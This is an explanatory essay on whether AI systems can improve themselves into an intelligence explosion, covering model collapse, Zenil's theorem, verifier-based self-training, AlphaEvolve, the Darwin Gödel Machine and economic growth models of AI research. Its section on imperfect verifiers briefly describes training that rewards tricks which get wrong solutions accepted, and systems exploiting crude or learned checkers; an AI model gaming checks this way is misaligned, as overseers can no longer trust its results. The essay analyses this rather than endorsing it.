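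The limits matter when the answer doesn't follow from information the machine already has. A model can't learn how many people live in Lagos through self-play, for example. Whether models can improve by learning from their own output therefore depends on how much of the work of building better ones can be reasoned out from existing information, as in chess, and how much requires collecting new data, as in a census.

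### Model collapse

The best-known evidence for the critics comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The text got worse with each generation. By the ninth, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline "model collapse".

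When a model learns from its own output, rare material disappears first, and later generations can't learn it once it is gone. If a phrase makes up one in every *N* phrases of a model's output, and the next dataset contains *N* phrases, the chance that the phrase is missing is (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*, or about 37 per cent.

But Shumailov's team had discarded most or all of the original data at each step. When they kept a tenth of it, the damage was much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then studied what happens if developers keep all the data and add each new batch to it. They worked out the answer exactly for linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to noisy data. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is 100 times as large after 100 generations. If the data accumulate, the error is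 at most its first value multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, a sum that stays below 1.65. Experiments with language models also showed no collapse when the data accumulated.

A model whose error stays bounded may still fail to improve. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite a result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Like a loop that collapses, one that stalls in this way would not lead to runaway improvement.

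Developers can, however, choose which model output to train on. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) described a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, comparing public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and that the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Model-written data has therefore helped produce better models, at least when people chose it carefully.

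### Zenil's theorem and its assumptions

Hector Zenil of King's College London has tried to turn model collapse into a general argument against the singularity. In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026), he describes the training data for each new model as a mixture:

training data = α × (fresh data from the world) + (1 − α) × (the current model's output)

He argues that the self-improvement a singularity needs would push α towards zero, and that the models would then degenerate. They would lose variety, as in the jackrabbit experiment, and their picture of the world would drift. Each round of training adds a small random error, and without fresh data nothing corrects it. After 100 rounds, the typical drift is ten times the error of one round.

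The argument needs several assumptions:

- Each model learns only to reproduce the distribution of its training data.
- Each round uses a finite sample and adds new error.
- The share of fresh data shrinks towards zero.
- Nothing reliable separates the model's good outputs from its bad ones.

The conclusion is hard to avoid given the first assumption. A model trained to imitate its own output already does so perfectly, so only errors will change it during training. Zenil's point applies to almost any network design.

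The third assumption is much more doubtful. Zenil himself proves that models of unlimited capacity converge on the truth if fresh data make up a constant share of each training mixture. If that share is 10 per cent, about a tenth of the original gap between model and truth remains after 22 rounds. Even a share that shrinks toward zero can be enough when training adds no error. If fresh data make up half of the first mixture, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on, a hundredth of the gap remains after 99 rounds.

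For Zenil, a machine improves autonomously only if the share of fresh data in its training shrinks toward zero. But a machine that no longer depends on human writing can still collect data from the world. Good's ultraintelligent machine could run experiments and read instruments, and every measurement would count as fresh data.

Zenil also makes an exception for AlphaZero, because the rules of chess determine who has won. He writes that his impossibility results hold wherever no formal environment that a computer can run determines what is true. That exempts games, formal proofs and many programming tasks, so the theorem can't show that models never improve by their own efforts. He expects trouble in open-ended fields, where the checker is a learned model or a crude rule that the system can exploit.

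Zenil's remedy is to have machines search for short programs that could have generated the data, with each extra bit of length halving a program's weight. These weights can't be calculated exactly, so any real system has to approximate them. In the revised version of his argument, he also grants that neural networks can produce new propositions. He now emphasizes whether a proposed law or design passes a test whose result doesn't depend on the model's own beliefs. AI agents that write and run programs are already tested in this way.

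### What a checker adds

A verifier gives self-training the direction that imitation lacks. Suppose a company wants a model to get better at programming and has 1,000 problems with automatic tests. One round might go like this:

1. The model proposes 64 solutions to each problem.
2. A computer runs every solution and checks whether it passes the tests.
3. The company keeps the solutions that passed and discards the others.
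4. It trains the model on the ones it kept, which makes similar solutions more likely next time.

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the model will solve about 96 per cent of the problems at least once, without a person writing any of the solutions. After training, each attempt is more likely to succeed, and the company can move on to harder problems.

The data processing inequality doesn't rule out a model learning from its own output, because the tests are a second source of information. If a solution has a one-in-twenty chance of passing, a pass provides 4.3 bits of information, while a failure provides less than a tenth of a bit. The difficulty of the problems therefore matters a lot. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, 64 attempts will almost certainly all fail, and the model will learn practically nothing from that round.

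Zenil's demand for a perfect verifier is too strict, but he is right to worry about imperfect ones. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and 1 per cent of wrong ones. If the model is right 5 per cent of the time, 84 per cent of the accepted solutions are correct, which makes them good training data. If the model is right only 0.1 per cent of the time, the verifier accepts ten wrong solutions for every correct one. A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can therefore spoil the training data on hard ones, and training will then reward whatever tricks got the wrong solutions accepted.

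Models have been poor substitutes for outside checks. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that systems which criticise and revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and that earlier language models often made their reasoning worse when they revised it without outside feedback. In Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia, one component proposed a solution, another checked it and a third revised it until it passed the check or the attempts ran out. DeepMind tried Aletheia on 700 open Erdős problems in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, only 6.5 per cent of the 200 answers that people could clearly evaluate were useful. Models have become far better at mathematics since then, but a proof checker such as Lean still has the advantage of not sharing their blind spots.

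### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Two systems from 2025 used checkers to improve computer code, including some of the code that AI runs on. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs. A user supplies a starting program and a function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve picks promising versions from its database and shows them to Gemini models, which suggest edits. It then runs and scores the edited programs and adds the promising ones to the database for later suggestions to build on.

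AlphaEvolve was tried on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* applied AlphaEvolve to the exponent, which OpenAI's model lowered two months later.

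AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of code used to train Gemini, the model it is built on, by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent, as VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reported. This feedback loop is real but weak, since it would take 69 generations to halve the training time if each one saved another 1 per cent.

People also contributed to the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator, and a poor one can lead the search to worthless programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Novikov's team restricted the system to problems a machine can grade, which excludes those that need manual experiments.

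The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to rewriting itself, using tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's design required. It began with a simple coding agent, which consisted of a language model and the code that gave it tools and instructions. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring high scorers that had few offspring. That agent studied the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. If the resulting agent worked and could still edit code, it joined the archive.

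The agents gave themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a step for reviewing their own work. A comparison run in which the original, unimproved agent made all the modifications did worse, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. Good's argument depends on this effect, though here it applied only to the code around a model.

Several successors changed how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools while working on a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) lets agents learn by comparing attempts. An agent that fails two tasks in the same way probably has a defect, whereas a single failure might be an accident. If another agent solved a task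 that the first one failed, the difference between their attempts may show what to fix.

| System | What the loop changed | Before and after | What people had fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that solve a given problem | 49 to 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 complex matrices | The problem, the scoring function, the starting program and the Gemini models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around a model | 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot | The model's weights, the tests, and the rules for choosing and keeping agents |
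| Mendel Gödel Machine | The code around a model | 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot | The model's weights, the tests, the search rules and the kinds of comparison |

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix problems in real Python software, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. The two Polyglot results do not show which method is better, because the agents used different models. Liu and colleagues also moved their final code to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which then scored 96.9 per cent, so the improvements were not limited to one model.

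The mathematical model behind the Mendel Gödel Machine limits how much an agent can improve. Liu and colleagues represent an agent as a string of *L* parts, each of which is right or wrong, and assume that a task needs *k* of them to be right. If *d* parts are wrong, the chance of success is ((*L* − *d*)/*L*)^*k*. With 100 parts and four needed for each task, the agent solves 41 per cent of tasks when 20 parts are wrong and 66 per cent when ten are. Once every part is right, the agent can't improve further. The model defines this perfect agent from the start, so the search can approach it faster or slower but can't change it.

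Real agents may not have so tidy a limit, but the unchanged language model still limits them in some way, and raising that limit requires training a better model. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper envisages agents that rewrite their own training code, but leaves this for later because training such models takes so much computing. Its agents also couldn't choose their own tests. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang mention, partly addresses this by letting the evaluators evolve alongside the agents, though somebody then has to make sure that the evaluators don't simply become more lenient.

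### Whether AI research is checkable enough

Patel now thinks AI research can supply the tests that such a loop needs. He held nearly the opposite view in December 2025, when he wrote in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress* that if researchers were close to building a machine that learned as people do, training models on checkable outcomes was "doomed". The mathematics results of 2026 changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicted AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and superintelligence by 2030.

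Patel begins with an objection from Toby Ord, who had written that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because an AI company is happy with a training method that works even if nobody knows why, whereas mathematicians want to understand things and are disappointed by a proof that teaches them nothing. Much of the progress in AI has come from trying combinations of existing ideas, which suits a machine that can keep trying them indefinitely and draw on a wide knowledge of the literature. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers already had its main ingredient, attention, before the transformer appeared in 2017, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the design two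 years earlier.

He adds that in every field where AI systems can check their answers and practise thousands of times, they have gone from worse than most people to better than anyone within a few years. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, quotes this passage in its account of the dispute.

Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define the score before a machine can raise it. In her view, turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replied in his follow-up that good measures already exist. Developers can measure how well a pretrained model predicts each word of text it has never seen. They could also see how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He argued that improvements in learning tend to be general, as when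 the transformer, designed for translation, turned out to be good at generating images.

These measures are useful, but they are weaker than a proof checker. Predicting text rewards a model for reproducing common mistakes as well as truths. Test scores are also noisy. Suppose a team tries 100 changes that make no difference, and tests each on 100 tasks that the model solves half the time. The best of them will appear to improve the score by about 12 percentage points through luck alone. Another test on fresh tasks would expose the mistake, but it takes time and computing. Test results are also less final than Lean's check of a proof, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The only sure way to find out is to train the large one.

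So researchers need judgement to decide which ideas deserve an expensive test. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that AI development also depends on many other skills learned through experience, such as coordinating dozens of projects or running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed doubts that even a very good automated researcher would be as good at inventing whole new approaches.

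Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, sees a similar shortage. Teaching a model to resist hidden malicious instructions requires experts at planting them, and he can hire only a limited number. He warned that if developers try to expand too quickly, "you'll just produce slop".

More efficient learning would ease the shortage. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more. Tom Davidson of Forethought takes this as proof that a far better learning algorithm is possible, and expects automated researchers to find one quickly. A system that had learned to pick up law, games and drug discovery from little data might need only a small sample of real experience to cope with the physical world. The human example shows that such learning is possible, but it is little evidence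 of how long the search will take, and the teenager's brain is itself the product of a very long period of evolution.

Reed thinks better algorithms wouldn't be enough, because some of the data doesn't exist yet. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, explaining their work aloud and answering the AI's questions. He expects that recording would take months before training could begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take more time. Reed thinks such delays would lengthen an AI takeoff by several years. He is therefore disputing the speed that Patel and Davidson expect, and his argument doesn't show that the loop could never close.

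## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

A loop can close and still fade, like the series of machines that halved its improvement each round and levelled off at 21 per cent. Researchers who want to know what separates a loop that fades from one that runs away usually start with a single equation. Ord examined it in August 2026:

*dA*/*dt* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is some measure of an AI system's capability, *dA*/*dt* is how fast it is improving, and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent *r* is the returns parameter. If *r* is 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed of improvement. If *r* is below 1, the speed less than doubles, and if *r* is above 1, it more than doubles.

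### Three values of r

Suppose capability starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year. Small differences in *r* then lead to very different results:

| Years | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | No finite value |

For *r* = 0.8 the solution is *A* = (1 + 0.2*t*)^5, where *t* is the time in years. Capability keeps rising, but its growth rate falls from 100 per cent a year at the start to 50 per cent after five years. For *r* = 1 the growth rate stays the same and capability grows exponentially, with *A* = e^*t*.

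For *r* = 1.2, the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − 0.2*t*)^5. Capability reaches 3,125 after four years and 100,000 six months later. As *t* approaches five years, the denominator approaches zero and capability grows without limit, which is called a finite-time singularity.

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real machine to follow that curve to infinity. Physicists usually take a singularity in a model as a sign that the model stops working before that point. The equation could still describe a long stretch of progress better than an exponential does, just as an exponential can describe the early growth of a population that later runs out of food.

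The first row of the table shows the three systems after a year, at 2.5, 2.7 and 3.1. Nobody can measure AI capability precisely enough to tell these values apart with confidence, so an estimate of *r* read off a graph of that first year would be unreliable.

### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent follows from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model, technology improves at the rate

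*dA*/*dt* = δ*L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If λ is 0.5, they get only 41 per cent more done, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this stepping on toes, and AI agents may do it too. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam looked at experiments with many agents working in parallel. He concluded that extra agents help solve many problems sooner, but that their gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, though he noted that the data were thin.

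The other exponent, β, describes how much harder ideas become to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Economists call this fishing out. If β is 0.3, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate that a fixed team can achieve by 19 per cent.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β. That is less than 1 whenever ideas are getting harder to find, so progress slows. Automation matters because it lets *A* affect *L*. Suppose AI does all the research, *C* is the amount of computing power available, and *A* is how much AI work each unit of computing power yields. The number of AI researchers is then *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

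*dA*/*dt* = δ*C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If *C* stays fixed, this is the original equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Automation adds λ to the exponent, so the loop runs away if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.5, for example, *r* is 1.2 when β is 0.3 and 0.8 when β is 0.7.

Suppose a company wants each doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, it needs 52 per cent more researchers for each new doubling, because ideas are getting harder to find. Once AI does the research, every doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers the company can run on the same chips. That is more than it needs, so the next doubling comes sooner. If β is 0.7, the company needs 164 per cent more researchers each time, so doubling their number is not enough and progress slows.

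This model is about efficiency, so it describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers but leaves their intelligence unchanged. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, because the machines could also work on making their successors smarter. Leaving out that possibility matters for Good's argument, which was about better designers and not just more of them. Nobody has a comparable equation for intelligence itself, partly because there is no agreed way to measure it.

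### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the equation with a fixed exponent, any growth faster than an exponential ends in a singularity. Ord found that this is a peculiarity of the formula. To see why, let the speed of improvement be any function of capability, *dA*/*dt* = *f*(*A*). Climbing a tiny distance *dA* then takes a time of *dA*/*f*(*A*), and adding up all these times gives the date at which capability becomes infinite:

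*t** = ∫ *dA*/*f*(*A*), from the starting level to infinity

There is a singularity at *t** if this sum is finite and *f*(*A*) stays above zero. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For *f*(*A*) = *A*^1.2, starting from 1, the sum is 1/0.2, or five years, as in the table.

If *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, doubling the capability more than doubles the speed, so growth is faster than any exponential. But the sum has no limit, so capability is finite on every date. The solution is *A* = *A*₀^(e^*t*), where *A*₀ is the starting level. A system that starts at 2 reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

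Such a formula could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises slightly, in proportion to the logarithm of *A*, as the others' discoveries spill over. Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003 because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

These equations also assume that every improvement feeds back immediately. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, where feedback grows in steps of about a tenth of a second because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. The length of each step is called the generation time, and for AI it may be months or years.

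If each round of self-improvement takes a year, ten years allow ten rounds. Even if every system is a million times as capable as the one before it, the last is 10^60 times as capable as the first, which is still a finite number. Rounds of fixed length therefore never produce a singularity, however large the improvements are.

If the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is

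12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

If the first round of self-improvement takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, so there is a singularity even if each round adds only one unit of capability. Shorter rounds alone don't guarantee this. If the *n*th round takes 12/*n* months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity.

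Ord proves that a loop of this kind reaches a singularity exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound. Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. The series of machines that levels off at 21 per cent would still level off there if its makers finished all the rounds in one afternoon.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, imagined a loop in 1985 that meets both conditions. If AIs did the research needed to double computer speeds, each doubling would make them think twice as fast, so the next would take half as long. The first might take two years, the second one year and the third six months, and speeds would become infinite after four years. But new chips need factories, and physics limits how fast a chip can run.

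Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can redesign the code around a model in seconds, but that code is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so the gains soon run out. A better pretraining method takes months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades.

The time it takes to run tests may limit how fast AI can improve itself. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that search for useful discoveries. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses to test, but their tests took just as long. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick. It needed 902 units when each test took 100 times as long, though the landscape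 of possible discoveries was also somewhat different. Much of AI research is closer to the quick case because it is done on computers, but a large training run is a slow test.

Suppose, then, that the rounds never get shorter than a month and each one improves the system by 10 per cent. Capability would triple every year. Ord considers a sequence like this plausible:

1. Capability grows exponentially at the pace of human researchers.
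2. AI does more and more of the work, the rounds get shorter, and growth is faster than exponential for a while.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
4. Capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

The ceiling could be the limit of what neural networks or silicon chips can do, well below the limit of intelligence itself, or it could come from missing training data.

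People living through the second stage might reasonably call it an intelligence explosion. Ord's result therefore counts against a finite-time singularity but does little to weaken Good's claim that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord warns that if research became ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, even if the shape of the curve didn't change.

### Chollet on loops that already exist

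François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that self-improving systems are all around us and don't explode. His main example was science, which produces knowledge and tools that help scientists do more science. The number of researchers had been doubling roughly every 15 to 20 years, but he judged progress to be roughly linear. He wrote that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920. He attributed this to the growing difficulty of discoveries, the effort of coordinating more people, and the longer education that a larger body of knowledge demands. He argued that when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks.

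He also thought Good was wrong to treat intelligence as a property of the individual mind alone. What a mind can do depends on its body, surroundings and culture, and most people with very high IQs achieve nothing extraordinary. No individual has ever designed anything more intelligent than themselves. If people build a machine more intelligent than they are, it will be the work of a civilization over many generations.

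This last point is probably true, but AI systems don't have to work as individuals. They can read what civilization has written down, and OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem already worked more like an institute than a single brain.

Science is a useful comparison, but it lacks the most important link in the growth equation. A discovery in physics may help other physicists, but it doesn't create new ones in proportion. The exponent for a fixed group of human scientists is 1 − β, and we should expect their progress to slow. The human population before modern times may be a closer parallel. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who studied its growth over a million years. More people had more ideas, and better ideas allowed the world to feed more people. Kremer found that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the population, which is the pattern of runaway growth.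 This closed loop accelerated for a very long time, until the twentieth century, when richer families chose to have fewer children. Better ideas then no longer led to more people, so one link in the loop had failed, much as Chollet would have predicted.

Whether progress is linear also depends on the scale, as does the size of the gains in intelligence that Chalmers needed to measure. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But 400 Elo points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially if we measure odds. Chollet had no agreed unit for scientific progress, so his straight line might be a curve on another scale. The choice of scale matters less to whether growth reaches a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm.

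### Thorstad's five doubts

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad attacked the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person. He gave five reasons to doubt it:

- Sustained growth at such a rate is an extraordinary claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- One slow step can hold up a whole process, however fast the others become.
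- Physics limits hardware. Transistors can't shrink for ever, and they give off heat.
- Large increases in computing power tend to bring much smaller increases in performance. In chess and weather forecasting, exponentially more computing has brought roughly linear gains.

He thought the hypothesis's main defenders had not answered these doubts. Good had asserted that an intelligence explosion would occur without defending the rate of growth it needs. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person covers a short stretch of the intelligence scale at best, and it can't show that the same proportion would hold across successive generations of machines.

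In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats a system's rate of improvement as its optimization power (the effort and skill that go into improving it) divided by its "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). He argues that once a system supplies most of its own optimization power, its growth will accelerate unless recalcitrance rises too fast. Thorstad replied that Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance were mainly speculative. One was that AI might be a single insight away from human level, and another was that a machine that learned to read well could suddenly absorb the whole internet. Either might produce one large jump but would not keep the growth going.

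Bostrom's fraction is another way of writing Jones's equation, with λ in the numerator and β in the denominator. Thorstad is right that Bostrom didn't estimate either. But if ideas get harder to find, that means only that β is above zero. A runaway requires β to be smaller than λ, so we need to know how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The think tank EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes the best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. The economist Nick Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. If there were 20 doublings over that period, each took only about 16 per cent more research than the one before. If AI running on those chips had done the research, and twice the transistors had meant twice the researchers, each doubling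 would have supplied 100 per cent more research, comfortably passing the test for a runaway. This doesn't show that chips were ever close to one, because chip-making also needs factories, materials and years of testing.

Ideas may also be running out more slowly than the historical figures suggest. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt used American data from 1960 to 2021 to study who becomes a researcher. As the profession expanded, it took in people with less aptitude for research, which lowered researchers' average ability by 37 to 53 per cent. Part of the apparent fall in productivity therefore comes from the change in who does research. Adding copies of an AI model would not lower average ability in this way, because every copy is equally able. But the copies would also share the same blind spots, which is a reason to expect a low λ.

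Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a simple version of it. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing for that process to zero, training still needs half as much as before. Progress would come in a spurt, then stall until AI learned to improve the other process too. They think AI will probably help most where checking the result takes little computing, as when it makes existing code run faster, and less with new network designs, which take large training runs to judge. Some of the easier improvements are also limited. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

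Thorstad concluded that the hypothesis was undersupported, which is a weaker claim than that it is false. In 2024 that was a fair judgement. His doubts show how a self-improvement loop could fade, but establishing that this one will fade requires estimates of λ and β for AI research.

### Estimates for AI research

In November 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas tried to do this in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that they found AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress had cost more research money than the last. They also fitted an economic model to the data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

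This evidence is better than a comparison with agriculture or chips because it concerns AI itself, and it moves the estimate of β further above zero. But we should expect the price of each unit of progress to rise in both of the imaginary companies above, including the one whose progress runs away. Research budgets also pay for larger training runs, so higher spending doesn't necessarily mean that ideas are getting harder to find. As Smith says, the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

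Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more optimistic about returns in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles once. Based on the history of software, including image-recognition programs, they thought the number was probably somewhat above 1, which would make runaway improvement through software alone a real possibility. In a related simulation, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a middle estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

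Eth and Davidson also call this number *r*, but it is the ratio λ/β, not the exponent in the growth equation, 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β and exceed 1 when λ is larger, but their values can otherwise differ. For example, a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 give a ratio of 1.2 and an exponent of 1.1.

At a ratio of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 78 per cent more researchers than the last. At 3.6 it takes only 21 per cent more, and at 0.4 it takes nearly six times as many. Runaway self-improvement is possible at the first two ratios but not at the third.

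The range is so wide largely because nobody outside the AI companies has good data. If progress and research effort have both grown steadily, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, we can estimate the ratio by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, both on a logarithmic scale. The figures they collect support quite different answers:

| Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in research effort per year | Ratio λ/β |
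|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining of the largest models) | 3.3-fold (if effort grows with the supply of chips) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining in general) | 2.5-fold (if effort grows with company staff) | 1.2 |
| 10-fold (everything that goes into a model) | 2.5-fold (if effort grows with company staff) | 2.5 |

People can choose the row that matches what they already expect, from a fading loop in the first to an explosion in the last. Research effort includes both staff and chips, so its growth rate should lie between theirs, but the companies don't publish what they spend on each.

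Even a ratio well above 1 describes only what happens once AI has taken over the research completely. Until then, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the ratio by how strongly better AI increases research effort and by how strongly more efficient algorithms improve the AI. Suppose a model that is 10 per cent more capable raises a company's effective research effort by only 3 per cent, since people still do most of the work. The factor for research effort is then about 0.3. If the ratio is 1.2 and the factor for algorithms is 1, the product is 0.36, far below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration. By their rough calculation, the real loop is still too weak to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

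Ord warns that a singularity depends on how returns behave over the whole course of growth, so no measurement over a limited stretch can confirm one or rule it out. Returns of 1.2 today could be 0.8 in three years, or the reverse. The outcome is also extremely sensitive to *r* near the threshold. With *k* at 1 per year, the simple equation reaches infinity after 50 years if *r* is 1.02 and never does if *r* is 0.98.

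### Computing power as a limit

Ord derives *r* = 1 + λ − β from an equation in which researchers are the only input needed to produce ideas, and computing power matters only because AI researchers run on it. But AI researchers also test their ideas by training models, which takes many chips. If an AI company suddenly had a million tireless researchers but no extra chips for experiments, how much faster would it progress?

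Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on whether thinking and computing are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as when a restaurant that is short of waiters lets its guests order on a screen. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, as when a restaurant hires extra cooks but has no free stove for them. A clever enough researcher might make up for a shortage of computing power by choosing experiments better or running them on small models. But if every promising idea eventually needs a large training run, even clever researchers will have to wait for computing power.

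Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose researchers and computing power start out equally important to a company's research, and the company multiplies its researchers by 100 while its computing power for experiments stays the same. In the standard formula, its effective research effort rises 30-fold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, its effort doesn't quite double, however many more researchers it adds. If σ is 0, its effort doesn't change.

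Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for the loop. If σ is above 1, a runaway occurs under the familiar condition that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, the shortage of computing power eventually cancels the benefit of extra AI researchers. A runaway is then possible only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research proceeds. In that case, human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

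To estimate σ, they collected data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing and researchers are substitutes, companies should have used far more computing per employee as a result.

The first method gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which means that when wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of computing, companies use about 28 per cent more computing for each employee. If this estimate is right, thinking and computing would be strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop the loop.

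The second method gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make AI researchers and chips almost perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve practically nothing without more chips.

Both results came from the same 27 annual records, but the two methods differ in what they count as the input researchers need. The first counts raw computing power, while the second counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, because a trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models become ten times bigger, the same money buys ten times as much input by the first method but only as many experiments as before by the second.

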